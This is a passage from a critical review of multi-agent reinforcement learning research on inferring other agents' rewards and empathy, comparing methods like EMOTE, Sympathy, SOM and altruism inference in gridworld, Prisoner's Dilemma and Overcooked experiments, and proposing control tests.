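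These comparisons don't directly test whether the inferred rewards are accurate. Senadeera and colleagues judge an inferred reward by whether it resembles the learning agent's own reward for the matching event, and EMOTE is built on the assumption that it does. EMOTE's estimates are more consistent between layouts than Sympathy's, which is a real improvement, but this consistency doesn't show that they are accurate.

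Consistent estimates did not produce consistent behaviour. E-Feature opened the door in 99 per cent of episodes in Assistive 1 and 40 per cent in Assistive 2. (The paper's summary gives EMOTE a door-opening rate above 83 per cent in the assistive games, which fits only Assistive 1.) Part of the drop has nothing to do with consideration, because the selfish baseline's rate also fell, from 44 to 9 per cent, presumably as the button was on its route less often. An open door is also worth less in Assistive 2, where it gives the independent agent access to only one more pellet.

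Senadeera and colleagues attribute Sympathy's low rate in Assistive 2 to the negative reward it inferred for opening the door. That may be part of the explanation, but two other results count against it. The benchmark opened the door in only 19 per cent of episodes, about as rarely as Sympathy, although the rewards it inferred were similar in the two layouts. And in 2022, Sympathy also inferred a negative reward for the door in Gridworld 2 but opened it almost as often as in Gridworld 1, so a negative reward can't be enough on its own to keep the door shut.

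Sympathy handled the newer games' button and randomly placed pellets in Assistive 1 but not in Assistive 2. The 2022 result for Gridworld 2 therefore seems to depend on details of that game, and is weaker evidence of a general tendency to help than it first appeared.

### Why the benchmark opened fewer doors than EMOTE

The benchmark assumes that the independent agent values its own pellets the way the learning agent values its own, and that the button has no value to an agent that can't press it. The benchmark's designers considered these assumptions correct. Yet in Assistive 2, both versions of EMOTE opened the door about twice as often as the benchmark did.

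Senadeera and colleagues write in the preprint that EMOTE gains its advantage by redrawing pellets as floor. This could account for more accurate estimates in general, but it doesn't explain why the advantage appears in Assistive 2 and not in Assistive 1, where the benchmark opened the door every time.

EMOTE's treatment of the button may matter more. In Assistive 2, the Imagination Network sometimes turned the button into a pellet. If this made the independent agent's reward for a button press look higher than it was, the learning agent had an extra reason to press. The benchmark hides the button, so it doesn't add this reason. In that case, EMOTE would have helped more often partly because it overestimated the independent agent's reward.

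The difference may also be due to chance, since it is only about 1.1 times its standard error. A higher door-opening rate is not always better, either. A considerate agent with an accurate model would sometimes leave the door shut when the button is far from its route or when the game will end before the independent agent can reach the extra pellet. Senadeera and colleagues do not calculate how often such an agent would open the door, so the benchmark's rate of 0.19 could be closer to the ideal than EMOTE's 0.40.

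### Harm and the cost of avoiding it

In the adversarial games, the harm rate follows the inferred reward more closely. Sympathy missed the independent agent's aversion to harm in Adversarial 1 and harmed that agent nearly as often as the selfish baseline did. In Adversarial 2, Sympathy inferred a strong aversion, and its harm rate fell to EMOTE's level. EMOTE inferred the aversion and did less harm than the selfish baseline in both games. This is the study's best evidence that the inferred rewards shape the learning agent's behavior, though it comes from only two games.

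Sympathy's errors in Adversarial 1 also hurt the learning agent. It won only 26 per cent of episodes, against 46 per cent for the selfish baseline, and still did not spare its neighbour. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the low win rate to training on the strong penalties that Sympathy inferred for taking a step and pressing the button.

Avoiding harm reduced EMOTE's wins far more in Adversarial 2 than in Adversarial 1. In Adversarial 1, E-Image's rate of harming the other agent was 33 percentage points lower than the selfish baseline's, and its win rate was only 5 points lower. In Adversarial 2, its harm rate was 17 points lower and its win rate was 26 points lower. E-Feature showed the same pattern. In Adversarial 2, each version of EMOTE lost about three wins for every two harmful episodes it avoided.

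This does not fit well with the idea that a considerate agent can complete its own task while giving up little. It is also the opposite of the Pac-Man result, even though the ghost, like the independent agent in Adversarial 2, only hunts. One possible reason is that the learning agent gets less warning in the newer games. Pac-Man could see three squares in each direction, and the ghost had to reach Pac-Man's square to kill it. In the EMOTE games, the learning agent sees only two squares in each direction, and the other agent can harm it from an adjacent square. If the learning agent steps towards a hunter three squares away, just out of sight, the hunter's next move can end the game. This makes it harder to keep clear of the hunter, and the ability to strike back may be more useful.

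The inferred rewards may also be responsible. A dedicated hunter gains by catching its prey, and a learning agent that gives weight to that gain has slightly less reason to stay alive. The published results do not show how many of the lost games ended in the learning agent's death and how many ran out of time. Those counts would help to distinguish these explanations.

The benchmark had the lowest harm rate in both games. Senadeera and colleagues attribute this to its hand-coded rules, which also swapped the button's status and so always identified the dangerous agent correctly, whereas EMOTE had to learn the reversal. But the benchmark won less often than either version of EMOTE. In Adversarial 2, it did harm in only 3 per cent of episodes and won 33 per cent. A more accurate model of the danger seems to have led the learning agent to do less harm without making it better at its own task.

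Some of the reduction in harm may also come from shorter episodes, because a learning agent that dies early has less time to harm anyone. This matters most for Sympathy and the benchmark in Adversarial 2, where each won less than half as often as the selfish baseline.

### Taking the other agents' pellets

In the three-agent game, the learning agent harms two independent agents when it walks over pellets they need. Senadeera and colleagues used this game to compare EMOTE with three earlier IRL methods: CSI, structured classification for IRL (SCIRL) and relative entropy IRL (RE). Like CSI, SCIRL begins with a classifier, but it builds its scores from the reward features that each action is expected to lead to. RE compares the observed agent's behaviour with that of a random policy. The learning agent gave the others' inferred rewards a fixed weight, so the sympathy function played no part.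 The benchmark here redraws the independent agents' pellets as the learning agent's own.

| Method | Win rate | Pellets taken from agent 1 | Pellets taken from agent 2 | Total taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 2.38 ± 0.38 | 1.66 ± 0.33 | 4.04 |
| E-Feature | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 1.88 ± 0.35 | 1.25 ± 0.31 | 3.13 |
| E-Image | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 1.75 ± 0.35 | 1.08 ± 0.30 | 2.83 |
| CSI | 0.87 ± 0.09 | 1.87 ± 0.33 | 1.33 ± 0.31 | 3.20 |
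| SCIRL | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 2.29 ± 0.37 | 1.72 ± 0.36 | 4.01 |
| RE | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 1.90 ± 0.35 | 1.26 ± 0.31 | 3.16 |
| Benchmark | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 1.75 ± 0.33 | 1.08 ± 0.30 | 2.83 |

The totals, which add the two pellet columns, measure harm more directly than a door-opening rate does, because an owner can no longer collect a pellet once it is taken. E-Image and the benchmark each took 30 per cent fewer pellets than the selfish baseline, and E-Feature took 23 per cent fewer. Both versions of EMOTE still won almost as often as the baseline. None of the reductions reaches twice its standard error, if the ± figures mean the same here as in the other games.

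Even the benchmark took 70 per cent as many pellets as an agent that ignored the others. It probably took some of them because walking around them would have required too many steps. It might have left more of them if it had given more weight to the others' rewards.

SCIRL had almost no effect on the number of pellets taken. CSI reduced it by about a fifth but had the lowest win rate, and again inferred a strong penalty for taking a step. Senadeera and colleagues write that SCIRL and RE won slightly more often than EMOTE but took more of the others' pellets. But RE differed from E-Feature by only 0.03 pellets per episode, which is far too small to matter.

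An agent trained on RE's rewards spared about as many pellets as one trained on E-Feature's. This is surprising because RE, unlike EMOTE, did not consistently infer that the independent agents valued their own pellets. EMOTE's estimates for a step were also closer to the learning agent's own. RE may have discouraged the learning agent from taking pellets through some other reward feature, or its errors may have partly cancelled out when the two agents' inferred rewards were added.

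## When knowledge of another's reward leads to help and when to exploitation

In Adversarial 1, the learning agents that had inferred how bad being harmed is for their neighbour did less harm. The same knowledge would be equally useful to an agent trying to hurt its neighbour as much as possible. How an agent uses its neighbour's inferred rewards depends on the weight it gives them and on which actions its own rewards encourage.

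### One set of inferred rewards under three weights

Suppose a learning agent has correctly inferred that its neighbour gains 10 points from eating one of its own pellets and loses 50 from being harmed. The numbers are illustrative, but the EMOTE agents of Senadeera and colleagues inferred rewards with the same signs. The learning agent scores each choice as its own gain plus w times its neighbour's gain. Unlike the selfishness weight β, w allows a negative weight on the neighbour.

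| Choice | Own gain | Neighbour's gain | w = 1 | w = 0 | w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive: make a detour to open the door | −5 | +10 | +5, opens it | −5, leaves it shut | −15, leaves it shut |
| Assistive: cross a button on the shortest path, which saves two steps | +2 | +10 | +12, crosses | +2, crosses | −8, walks around |
| Adversarial: harm the neighbour for a bonus | +10 | −50 | −40, spares it | +10, harms it | +60, harms it |
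| Adversarial, if harming cost 10 points | −10 | −50 | −60, spares it | −10, spares it | +40, harms it |

All three agents use the same inferred rewards. The second and fourth rows distinguish the indifferent agent (w = 0) from the spiteful one (w = −1), while the ordinary choices in the other two rows do not.

An agent that gives zero weight to its neighbour's reward can still use its knowledge of that reward. If it has pressed the button in the adversarial game and knows that its neighbour wants a particular yellow pellet, it can wait beside that pellet and collect 10 points when the neighbour arrives. It exploits the neighbour only to gain points, not out of ill will.

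Errors in the inferred rewards affect both the kind agent and the spiteful one. If the learning agent wrongly infers that its neighbour loses no reward when harmed, the kind, indifferent and spiteful agents all value an ordinary attack at +10. The kind agent then attacks, and the spiteful agent is no keener to attack than the indifferent one. Senadeera and colleagues' earlier method produced this error in Adversarial 1.

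### Seeing a partner's need and sharing it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding another's state of mind, from affective empathy, which is sharing the other's feelings. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built simple versions of both into learning agents. Each agent has an energy level and earns reward by bringing it closer to a desired state, much as an animal does by eating. With cognitive empathy, the agent can observe its partner's energy level. With affective empathy, its partner's needs count as partly its own:

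D = D_self + 0.5 · D_partner.

Here D is the agent's drive, which measures how far the agent is from its desired state, and the agent's reward is proportional to the fall in D.

Yoshida and Man compared agents with neither, one or both kinds of empathy. Their first environment is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to a Partner that can't do anything for itself. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, and food restores it. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

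Possessors rarely passed food if they had no empathy or could only observe the Partner's energy. Possessors with affective empathy sustained both agents for long periods. The results were similar in a corridor where the Possessor had to carry food to the Partner and in an open field where both agents could move and feed each other.

The first result follows almost directly from the rules. Passing food never raises the Possessor's energy, so an agent rewarded only for its own energy does best by always eating, whatever it can see. Yoshida and Man make this point before running the simulation.

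The open field is a better test because a selfish agent there might benefit from keeping its partner able to move. Agents occasionally have accidents that leave them unable to move until their partner feeds them. Agents without affective empathy still did not learn to help, but they had little to gain from having a partner who could help them later. While both agents could move, each had a 0.0005 chance of an accident per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the prospect of an agent's next accident counted for only about 5 per cent as much as an accident happening now.

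Possessors with only affective empathy couldn't see whether the Partner was hungry, so they passed food often and indiscriminately. Those with both kinds of empathy were more likely to pass it when the Partner's energy was low.

In a further experiment, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from an "emotional expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network produced from the energy level. Because both agents had the same network, the Possessor could train a decoder on its own expressions and energy levels, then apply it to the Partner's expressions. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the corridor when the Possessor used the decoder.

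| Kind of empathy | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Training the decoder added about 1,600 steps when the Possessor had both cognitive and affective empathy, but only about 50 when it had cognitive empathy alone. A better model of the Partner made a large difference only when the Partner's needs also affected the Possessor's reward. Yoshida and Man did not expect affective empathy to help when the decoder was untrained, and suggest that it may have done so because energy in the corridor varies continuously.

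### Concern on one side or both

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested the same separation with agents that can hurt each other. The agents use active inference, which means they choose actions that minimise expected free energy. Here that amounts to maximising expected payoff, with a bonus in some runs for learning about the partner. An empathy parameter, λ, sets how much the partner's payoff counts. At λ = 0 the agent considers only its own payoff, and at λ = 1 only its partner's. The researchers describe λ as empathic concern and reserve "affective empathy" for shared feelings, which they do not model. In their terms, Yoshida and Man's coupling is closer to concern.

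The agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that its partner will cooperate. Choosing to cooperate instead of defecting lowers the agent's own expected payoff by 1 + p and raises its partner's by 4 − p. The weighted advantage of cooperating is therefore

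λ(4 − p) − (1 − λ)(1 + p) = 5λ − p − 1.

The agent favours cooperation when λ is above (1 + p)/5, which is 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect and 0.4 if it is certain to cooperate. An agent with λ = 0.3 that looks only one round ahead should therefore cooperate with a sure defector and defect against a sure cooperator. This is because the agent loses 1 point to give a defector 4, but loses 2 points to give a cooperator 3.

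When both agents had the same λ, mutual cooperation rose steeply as λ increased. The table shows how often both cooperated, with and without a component that learned about the partner during play.

| λ for both agents | With learning about the partner | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 99.7% |

Learning about the partner helped agents cooperate at intermediate values of λ. With the learning component and λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. But when agents had no concern for their partner (λ = 0), they never settled into mutual cooperation, with or without the component.

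The agent's predictions about its partner may matter more than these comparisons suggest. Albarracin and colleagues report two sets of runs in which the partner had λ = 0.7 and neither agent learned about the other. When the first agent had λ = 0.2, both agents cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds in one set and 1.8 per cent in the other. The formula fits both figures almost exactly if the first agent expected its partner to defect in the first set and cooperate in the second. If so, expecting defection made the agent far more cooperative.

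When only one agent cared about the other's welfare, it was exploited. An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that kept defecting, and earned an average of 4.99 points per round less than its partner. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the empathic agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated. Because λ was fixed, the agent could not reduce its concern for its partner. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on what the agent learns about its partner.

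But the selfish agents did not need to understand their partners to exploit them. They gained the same 4.99-point advantage with or without the learning component, because defecting in a single round scores higher whatever the partner does. The Prisoner's Dilemma results therefore show that knowledge without concern does not produce cooperation between these agents, but they can't show that knowledge makes exploitation more effective.

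A negative weight also made no visible difference. Pairs of spiteful agents defected together in every round, and pairs of selfish agents did so in 99.9 per cent of rounds. As in the third row of the first table, a selfish agent already gains reward by harming the other, so spite does not change the behaviour.

An agent that knows its partner's reward can cooperate without caring much about its partner's welfare if the partner returns favours. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move, agents with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds when they looked one round ahead and in 95 per cent when they looked two rounds ahead.

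Even a wholly selfish agent does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat. Suppose the agent cooperated last time, so tit-for-tat will cooperate now. Cooperating now and defecting next round earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting in both rounds earns 5 + 1 = 6. The agent therefore cooperates now and plans to defect later, but it makes the same calculation each round and so never defects. The independent agents in the door games cannot return a favour, so this reason for helping does not apply there.

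### A weight that changes sign

The weight an agent gives another's reward can depend on who is ahead, as it does for the inequity-averse agents of Mohamed and colleagues. Such an agent benefits when those behind it gain and when those ahead of it lose, so it can be generous to one neighbour and hostile to another.

Accurate knowledge of others' rewards can be dangerous when agents are inequity-averse. In the apple-sharing game Commons Harvest, firing the beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from its target, so an agent that is far behind can close the gap with little loss to itself. Inequity-averse agents that saw one another's true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and ended with a combined score of about −1,935.

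Similar agents that had to estimate the others' rewards kept harvesting. But tuning had also made them less averse to being behind, which gave them less reason to fire, so this result doesn't show that they stayed peaceful because they couldn't see the others' rewards.

### Models that help an agent compete

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence that knowing another's goal can help a competitor. In its method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), an agent feeds its own goal and its estimate of the other agent's goal into its neural network. After the other agent moves, the first agent runs the same network from the other's position and adjusts the estimated goal until the network predicts that move.

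Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM in two cooperative games and one competitive game. In the coin game, each agent has a secret colour, and both receive the same reward, which rises with the number of coins collected in either agent's colour and falls with the number collected in a third colour. In the door game, one agent must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to its goal. Both earn 3 points when either reaches its goal, so the agent at the switch has to work out which door the other needs.

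In the competitive recipe game, each agent has to collect three items, but the grid has only enough items for one agent to finish. Suppose one agent needs two suns and a star while its rival needs two stars and a moon, and the grid has only two stars. If the first agent knows its rival's recipe, it can take a star early, which advances its own recipe and prevents the rival from finishing.

In all three games, SOM did better than agents that did not explicitly infer the other agent's goal, though only slightly in the door game. In the recipe game, it won about 75 to 80 per cent of matches against those agents. Agents that were given the opponent's true recipe beat SOM by a large margin, so more accurate knowledge gave a greater competitive advantage.

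The same method therefore worked for both cooperation and competition. But the cooperative games did not test altruism, because the agents shared rewards, which gave even a selfish agent a reason to help.

In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo studied a network trained only to compete. It played matching pennies, in which two players each pick one of two options, and one player wins if their choices match while the other wins if they differ. The network trained against 310 computer opponents, with a new one every 150 rounds, without being told which one it was facing.

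Ostrow and colleagues could identify the type of opponent from the network's internal activity with 95 per cent accuracy after 20 rounds of play. When they shifted this activity towards the pattern for a different opponent, the network's winnings fell to chance level. The shift did not directly affect the part of the activity that selects a coin, so the network seems to use its representation of the opponent to decide how to play.

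Competition was thus enough to produce a useful model of other players, but the model captured how they played, not what was good for them. Some opponents only repeated a fixed sequence of choices, so they had no welfare for the network to represent.

### Whether an indifferent agent would learn about welfare

So far, the model and the weight have been separate parts that a designer can combine freely. They may be harder to separate in an agent that learns everything from its own rewards. If none of those rewards depend on how its neighbour fares, training will do little to teach it the difference between a serious harm to the neighbour and a minor inconvenience. An exploiter that understands its victim's welfare in detail might therefore be less likely to arise than the table of weights suggests.

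The matching-pennies network fits this view, since it learned what it needed to win. An agent's priorities also affect what it observes. The selfish baseline seldom opened the door in Assistive 2, so it rarely saw what its neighbour would do with the door open. Mohamed and colleagues had a related problem with their agents' reward models. An agent that only cleans the river may stop receiving rewards for apples and forget how much reward an apple gives. To prevent this, they kept training the agents on stored examples of past rewards. Here the risk comes from doing too much for others, so concern for others does not always improve an agent's model.

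Other results show that an agent can have accurate knowledge of another without being concerned for it. Yoshida and Man's Possessor learned to read its Partner's energy by studying itself, but this knowledge did not make it help. Albarracin and colleagues' selfish agents had the same component for learning about their partners as the empathic ones. In both cases, though, the designers trained or built the model of the partner separately from the agent's rewards, so these experiments do not show that an indifferent agent would develop such a model by itself.

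The SOM results come closer to testing this, because competitors could use knowledge of the other agent's goal for their own gain. SOM inferred that goal correctly in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes across the cooperative and competitive games, so competition does not seem to have made the inference much worse.

Agents can also fail to learn about another agent when they have good reason to. In the coin game, two other types of agent predicted their partner's next move about half the time. They still did not learn to prefer coins in their partner's colour to coins that lowered the shared reward, although this preference would have benefited them.

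None of these experiments includes a more direct test, which would train the same network from reward alone, vary the weight that the reward gives to another agent's welfare, and measure how accurately the network's internal activity represents that welfare.

Whether an agent helps or exploits another may also depend on which facts about the other's welfare it needs. A competitor in the recipe game needs to know which items its rival wants, but not how much the rival would mind losing. A helper needs to know how much the other agent would benefit, and a spiteful agent needs to know how much harm an attack would do when attacking reduces its own reward. An agent trained only to win could therefore become very good at exploiting others without learning enough about their welfare to help them well.

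## Telling concern for the other agent from other causes of the same behaviour

An agent can open the door or spare the ghost without giving any weight to the other agent's reward. The button may lie on the way to a pellet, or opening the door may itself earn points. The agent may also be giving its neighbour more options without estimating what the neighbour wants. In the adversarial games, an agent may keep its distance because that policy is easier to learn, as Senadeera and colleagues suggest for Pac-Man, or to protect itself.

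All of these causes fit the published behaviour to some degree, but they predict different behaviour once the game changes.

### A reward for the door itself

The 2022 agents show how a reward for helping can turn into a reward for opening doors. In Gridworld 1, the inferred reward of 10.8 points is for the door opening, and none of the features records whether anyone is behind it. With the same weights, opening the door to an empty room would still raise the mixed reward at any β below about 0.91, and the formula keeps β below 0.73 when c is 1.

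In Gridworld 2, the door has a negative weight and the positive weight is on the neighbour's pellets. With no neighbour to eat them, the learning agent would have no reason to open the door. So although two agents trained by the same method both opened the door for a real neighbour, probably only one of them would open it if the room were empty.

The 10.8 points came from watching the neighbour, so the Gridworld 1 agent doesn't simply have a preference for doors. But it has learned a rule that suited one neighbour in one layout, and its reward includes no signal for when the rule stops being useful.

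### Helping by widening another agent's options

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained agents to help without inferring any rewards. Their helper tries to increase the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, can reach. Having more states within reach is useful for most goals, so the helper will often help the leader without knowing the leader's goal.

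They measure the leader's choice in three ways. Discrete choice counts the states that the leader could be in after n steps. Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each state is:

EC(s) = −Σ P(s′) · log P(s′),

where P(s′) is the probability that the leader, following its usual policy from state s, is in state s′ after n steps. If it is equally likely to be in any of four states, its choice is log 4, or about 1.39. If it is certain to be in one particular state, its choice is 0. Immediate choice applies the same formula to the leader's next move alone. The calculation holds the helper's own actions fixed, so that the helper can't raise its score just by moving around unpredictably.

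In the Door Scenario, the leader's apple is behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper gets no points for the apple and has no task of its own. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future stood on the switch, and the leader got its apple. Helpers with short horizons and low discount factors did not learn to do this.

In the Dead End Scenario, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a narrow passage. A helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance. This kept the leader out of an area where it would have had few places to go, but also kept it from the apple, the only thing it wanted. A helper with a long horizon and a high discount factor stayed out of the way. An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, failed in at least one of the two scenarios at each of the three horizons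 that Franzmeyer and colleagues tried. A helper rewarded when the leader got the apple succeeded in both.

In less contrived games, choice and reward tend to rise together. In one foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader had 55 per cent of the maximum immediate choice and earned 94 per cent of the normalised reward with a cooperative partner, compared with 19 per cent and 4 per cent with a partner that moved at random. A helper trained only to increase the leader's choice ended up about as useful as one trained on the leader's reward.

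The ordinary door games therefore can't distinguish an agent that cares about its neighbour's reward from one that cares about its neighbour's options. Only a game in which more options leave the neighbour no better off, or worse off, can distinguish them.

The leader's choice depends on its policy, which depends on what it wants. So a helper that uses these measures has some information about the leader's goals, though it never represents them as gains and losses.

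### One act that fits two reward functions

As a made-up example, suppose an open door is worth 10 points to the neighbour, and two learning agents differ in their own reward for opening it and in the weight they give the neighbour's points.

| | Own reward for opening | Weight on the neighbour | Total with the neighbour inside | Total with the room empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −1 | 0.5 | −1 + 0.5 × 10 = +4 | −1 |
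| Agent B | +4 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

With the neighbour inside, both agents value opening the door at 4 points, so they would open it equally often and make the same detours to reach it, even if they sometimes made mistakes. When the room is empty, agent A leaves the door shut and agent B opens it.

The second game can use another neighbour instead of an empty room. If x is the agent's own reward for opening the door and w is the weight it gives to the neighbour's gain, the first game shows only that x + 10w = 4. Suppose the second neighbour gains 4 points from the door and the agent now values opening it at 1 point. Then x + 4w = 1, so w = 0.5 and x = −1. In practice, an observer would have to estimate each total, for instance by raising the penalty until the agent stops opening the door.

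This example assumes that the observer knows what the door is worth to each neighbour. Villin and Dimitrakakis, who published the final version of their paper at AAMAS in 2026, deal with the harder problem of inferring everybody's rewards and altruism at once. In their model, agent i in a group of n agents has the reward

R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) · Σ r_k,

where r_i is what it gains by its own lights, the sum adds up the same quantity for the other agents, and λ_i is its altruism level. With two agents, λ is the weight w in the example.

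### Why a second partner helps

One ambiguity, called potential shaping, leaves an agent's own rewards uncertain even when λ is known. It also affects IRL with a single agent. Suppose an agent with no interest in the door is given 4.5 points for opening it and loses half a point in every later round that the door stays open. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses exactly cancel the 4.5 points, so the agent behaves as before. An observer could not tell whether it likes opening doors and dislikes open ones, or doesn't care about either.

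But the losses cancel the gain only if the door stays open. If the partner shut the door straight away, the agent would collect 4.5 points each time it reopened the door, so it would keep reopening it, whereas an agent with no interest in doors would not. Changing the partner exposes rewards that happened to cancel before, because it changes the consequences of the agent's actions.

Comparing an agent's behaviour across groups also separates its altruism from its own rewards. An observer who overestimates the agent's altruism level, λ, can only explain its behaviour by adjusting the agent's own rewards, the other agents' rewards or the long-term value of different states. Some combination of adjustments may work in one group, but none works in two groups that behave differently enough, so the observer can recover each altruism level exactly. This doesn't require many groups. Adding one spare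 agent to a group of n allows three groups of n, each leaving out a different agent, so everyone appears at least twice.

"Differently enough" means that the matrix describing how each action changes the state, given what the others do, meets a rank condition. Villin and Dimitrakakis admit that this condition is hard to verify in practice. Their model also assumes that each agent has the same altruism level whoever it is with. The 2022 learning agent breaks this assumption, since its β changes from move to move. Favouritism is a more general worry. If an agent is kind to one partner and indifferent to another, a method that assumes a fixed λ will attribute the difference to something other than altruism.

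### How well the inference works

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested two Bayesian methods. Both start with a range of possible rewards and altruism levels and use the observed play to infer which are most plausible. The direct reward posterior (DRP) assumes that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent more often chooses the moves that are better given what the others do. It then calculates how likely the observed moves would be under each set of rewards. The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) first estimates the agents' policies and then gives more weight to rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal.

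The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players were drawn from four agents, which can form four different groups of three. The table shows the error in the inferred altruism levels, on a scale where random guessing would average 1. Each method had 200 recordings of play in total, either all from one group or spread across all four.

| Method | Error with four groups | Error with one group |
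|---|---|---|
| PORP, best version | 0.024 ± 0.003 | 0.352 ± 0.133 |
| DRP | 0.040 ± 0.007 | 0.059 ± 0.008 |

Two earlier methods, which learned from only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313. Using several groups also reduced PORP's error in the agents' own rewards about sevenfold.

DRP's success with one group need not contradict the theory, which concerns what can be inferred from behaviour alone. A Bayesian method adds starting assumptions, which can favour one explanation over others that fit the behaviour equally well. The simulated agents also played exactly the kind of equilibrium that DRP assumes. DRP did worse in games with four players, where more data increased its errors.

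The second test was a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with three chefs who worked in pairs. One got points for cooking, another for delivering and the third for both. All were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings, then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that used the inferred rewards and an altruism level they set between −8 and 8.

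With all three pairs to learn from, PORP produced partners that behaved almost exactly like partners with the true rewards. One of the earlier methods did much worse. As the researchers increased its partner's altruism, the human-role chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the partner was giving a large positive weight to the wrong rewards. Someone watching the chef do worse might reasonably have inferred that the partner was spiteful.

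These results come from simulated agents in games small enough to solve without neural networks.

### Controls for the two games

A researcher who doesn't need a full estimate of λ can use a few controls instead. In the door game, two changes separate the main explanations.

| Cause of the door-opening | Neighbour wants to get out | Empty room | Neighbour prefers the door shut |
|---|---|---|---|
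| Concern for the neighbour's reward | Opens | Leaves it shut | Leaves it shut |
| Widening the neighbour's options | Opens | Leaves it shut | Opens |
| Reward for the door itself | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Button on the way to a pellet | Opens if on the route | Opens if on the route | Opens if on the route |

A neighbour might prefer the door shut if a third agent outside would come in and take its pellets. The learning agent needs a way to find this out, so the neighbour should have its own switch. If the neighbour regularly walked to the switch to shut the door, this would show that an open door is bad for it.

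In the adversarial games, one control removes the reward for harming the other agent. A second replaces the harm with a harmless touch that still earns the bonus. The table includes indifference and spite for comparison.

| What drives the learning agent | Harm earns a bonus | Harm earns nothing | Harmless touch earns the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other's reward | Spares it | Spares it | Touches it |
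| A fixed rule of keeping away | Spares it | Spares it | Keeps away |
| Caution about its own safety | Spares it | Spares it | Keeps away if the danger may return |
| Indifference | Harms it | Harms it only by accident | Touches it |
| Spite | Harms it | Harms it | Touches it |

The harmless touch is the more useful control for Pac-Man because it distinguishes restraint from avoidance. If the sympathetic Pac-Man passed up a harmless touch worth 50 points, its low harm rate would be weak evidence of regard for the ghost. Making the ghost permanently harmless would then distinguish the two remaining explanations, caution and a fixed rule. A cautious agent would collect the points once it had learned that it was safe, while an agent with a fixed rule would not.

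Making harm worthless in Pac-Man takes more than removing the 50-point bonus, because harming the ghost also makes Pac-Man safer. In the control where a touch is harmless, the other agent has to behave differently, for example by not running away. The Pac-Man ghost follows the same policy either way, so a learning agent that relies on the ghost's behaviour couldn't tell whether a touch was harmful.

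A trained network may also fail a control because the situation is unfamiliar. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that driving policies performed worse when the other vehicles were removed from simulated roads, although an empty road should be easier. A learning agent that has always had a neighbour might likewise behave strangely in an empty room, and opening the door there would not prove that it values opening doors for its own sake. Including some empty rooms in training and testing the agent on new layouts would be safer. The 2022 experiments include none of these controls.

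### Looking for the other agent inside the network

Researchers can also look inside the learning agent, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can use one agent's activity to predict where another agent is going, the first agent's network contains information about the other's goal. In an ordinary network, any model of the other agent would be mixed in with everything else, but Senadeera and colleagues built EMOTE's as a separate part that people can read without a probe.

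In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) used probes on three agents that had to cover three landmarks between them. A probe on the first hidden layer of one agent's network could predict another agent's final landmark with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Probes on the raw observations were less accurate, so the network had made the information easier to extract.

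Matiisen and colleagues first trained the agents with the original method, which gave each agent a favourite landmark. In successful episodes, one agent went to the same landmark 99 per cent of the time, so a probe could predict its goal almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. When that agent worked with two scripted partners that each went straight to a fixed landmark, the team covered all three landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes if the agent's favourite was free, and in 5 per cent or fewer if it was not. The researchers fixed this by shuffling the agents' order in every training episode, and took the 50 to 70 per cent figure from the shuffled agents.

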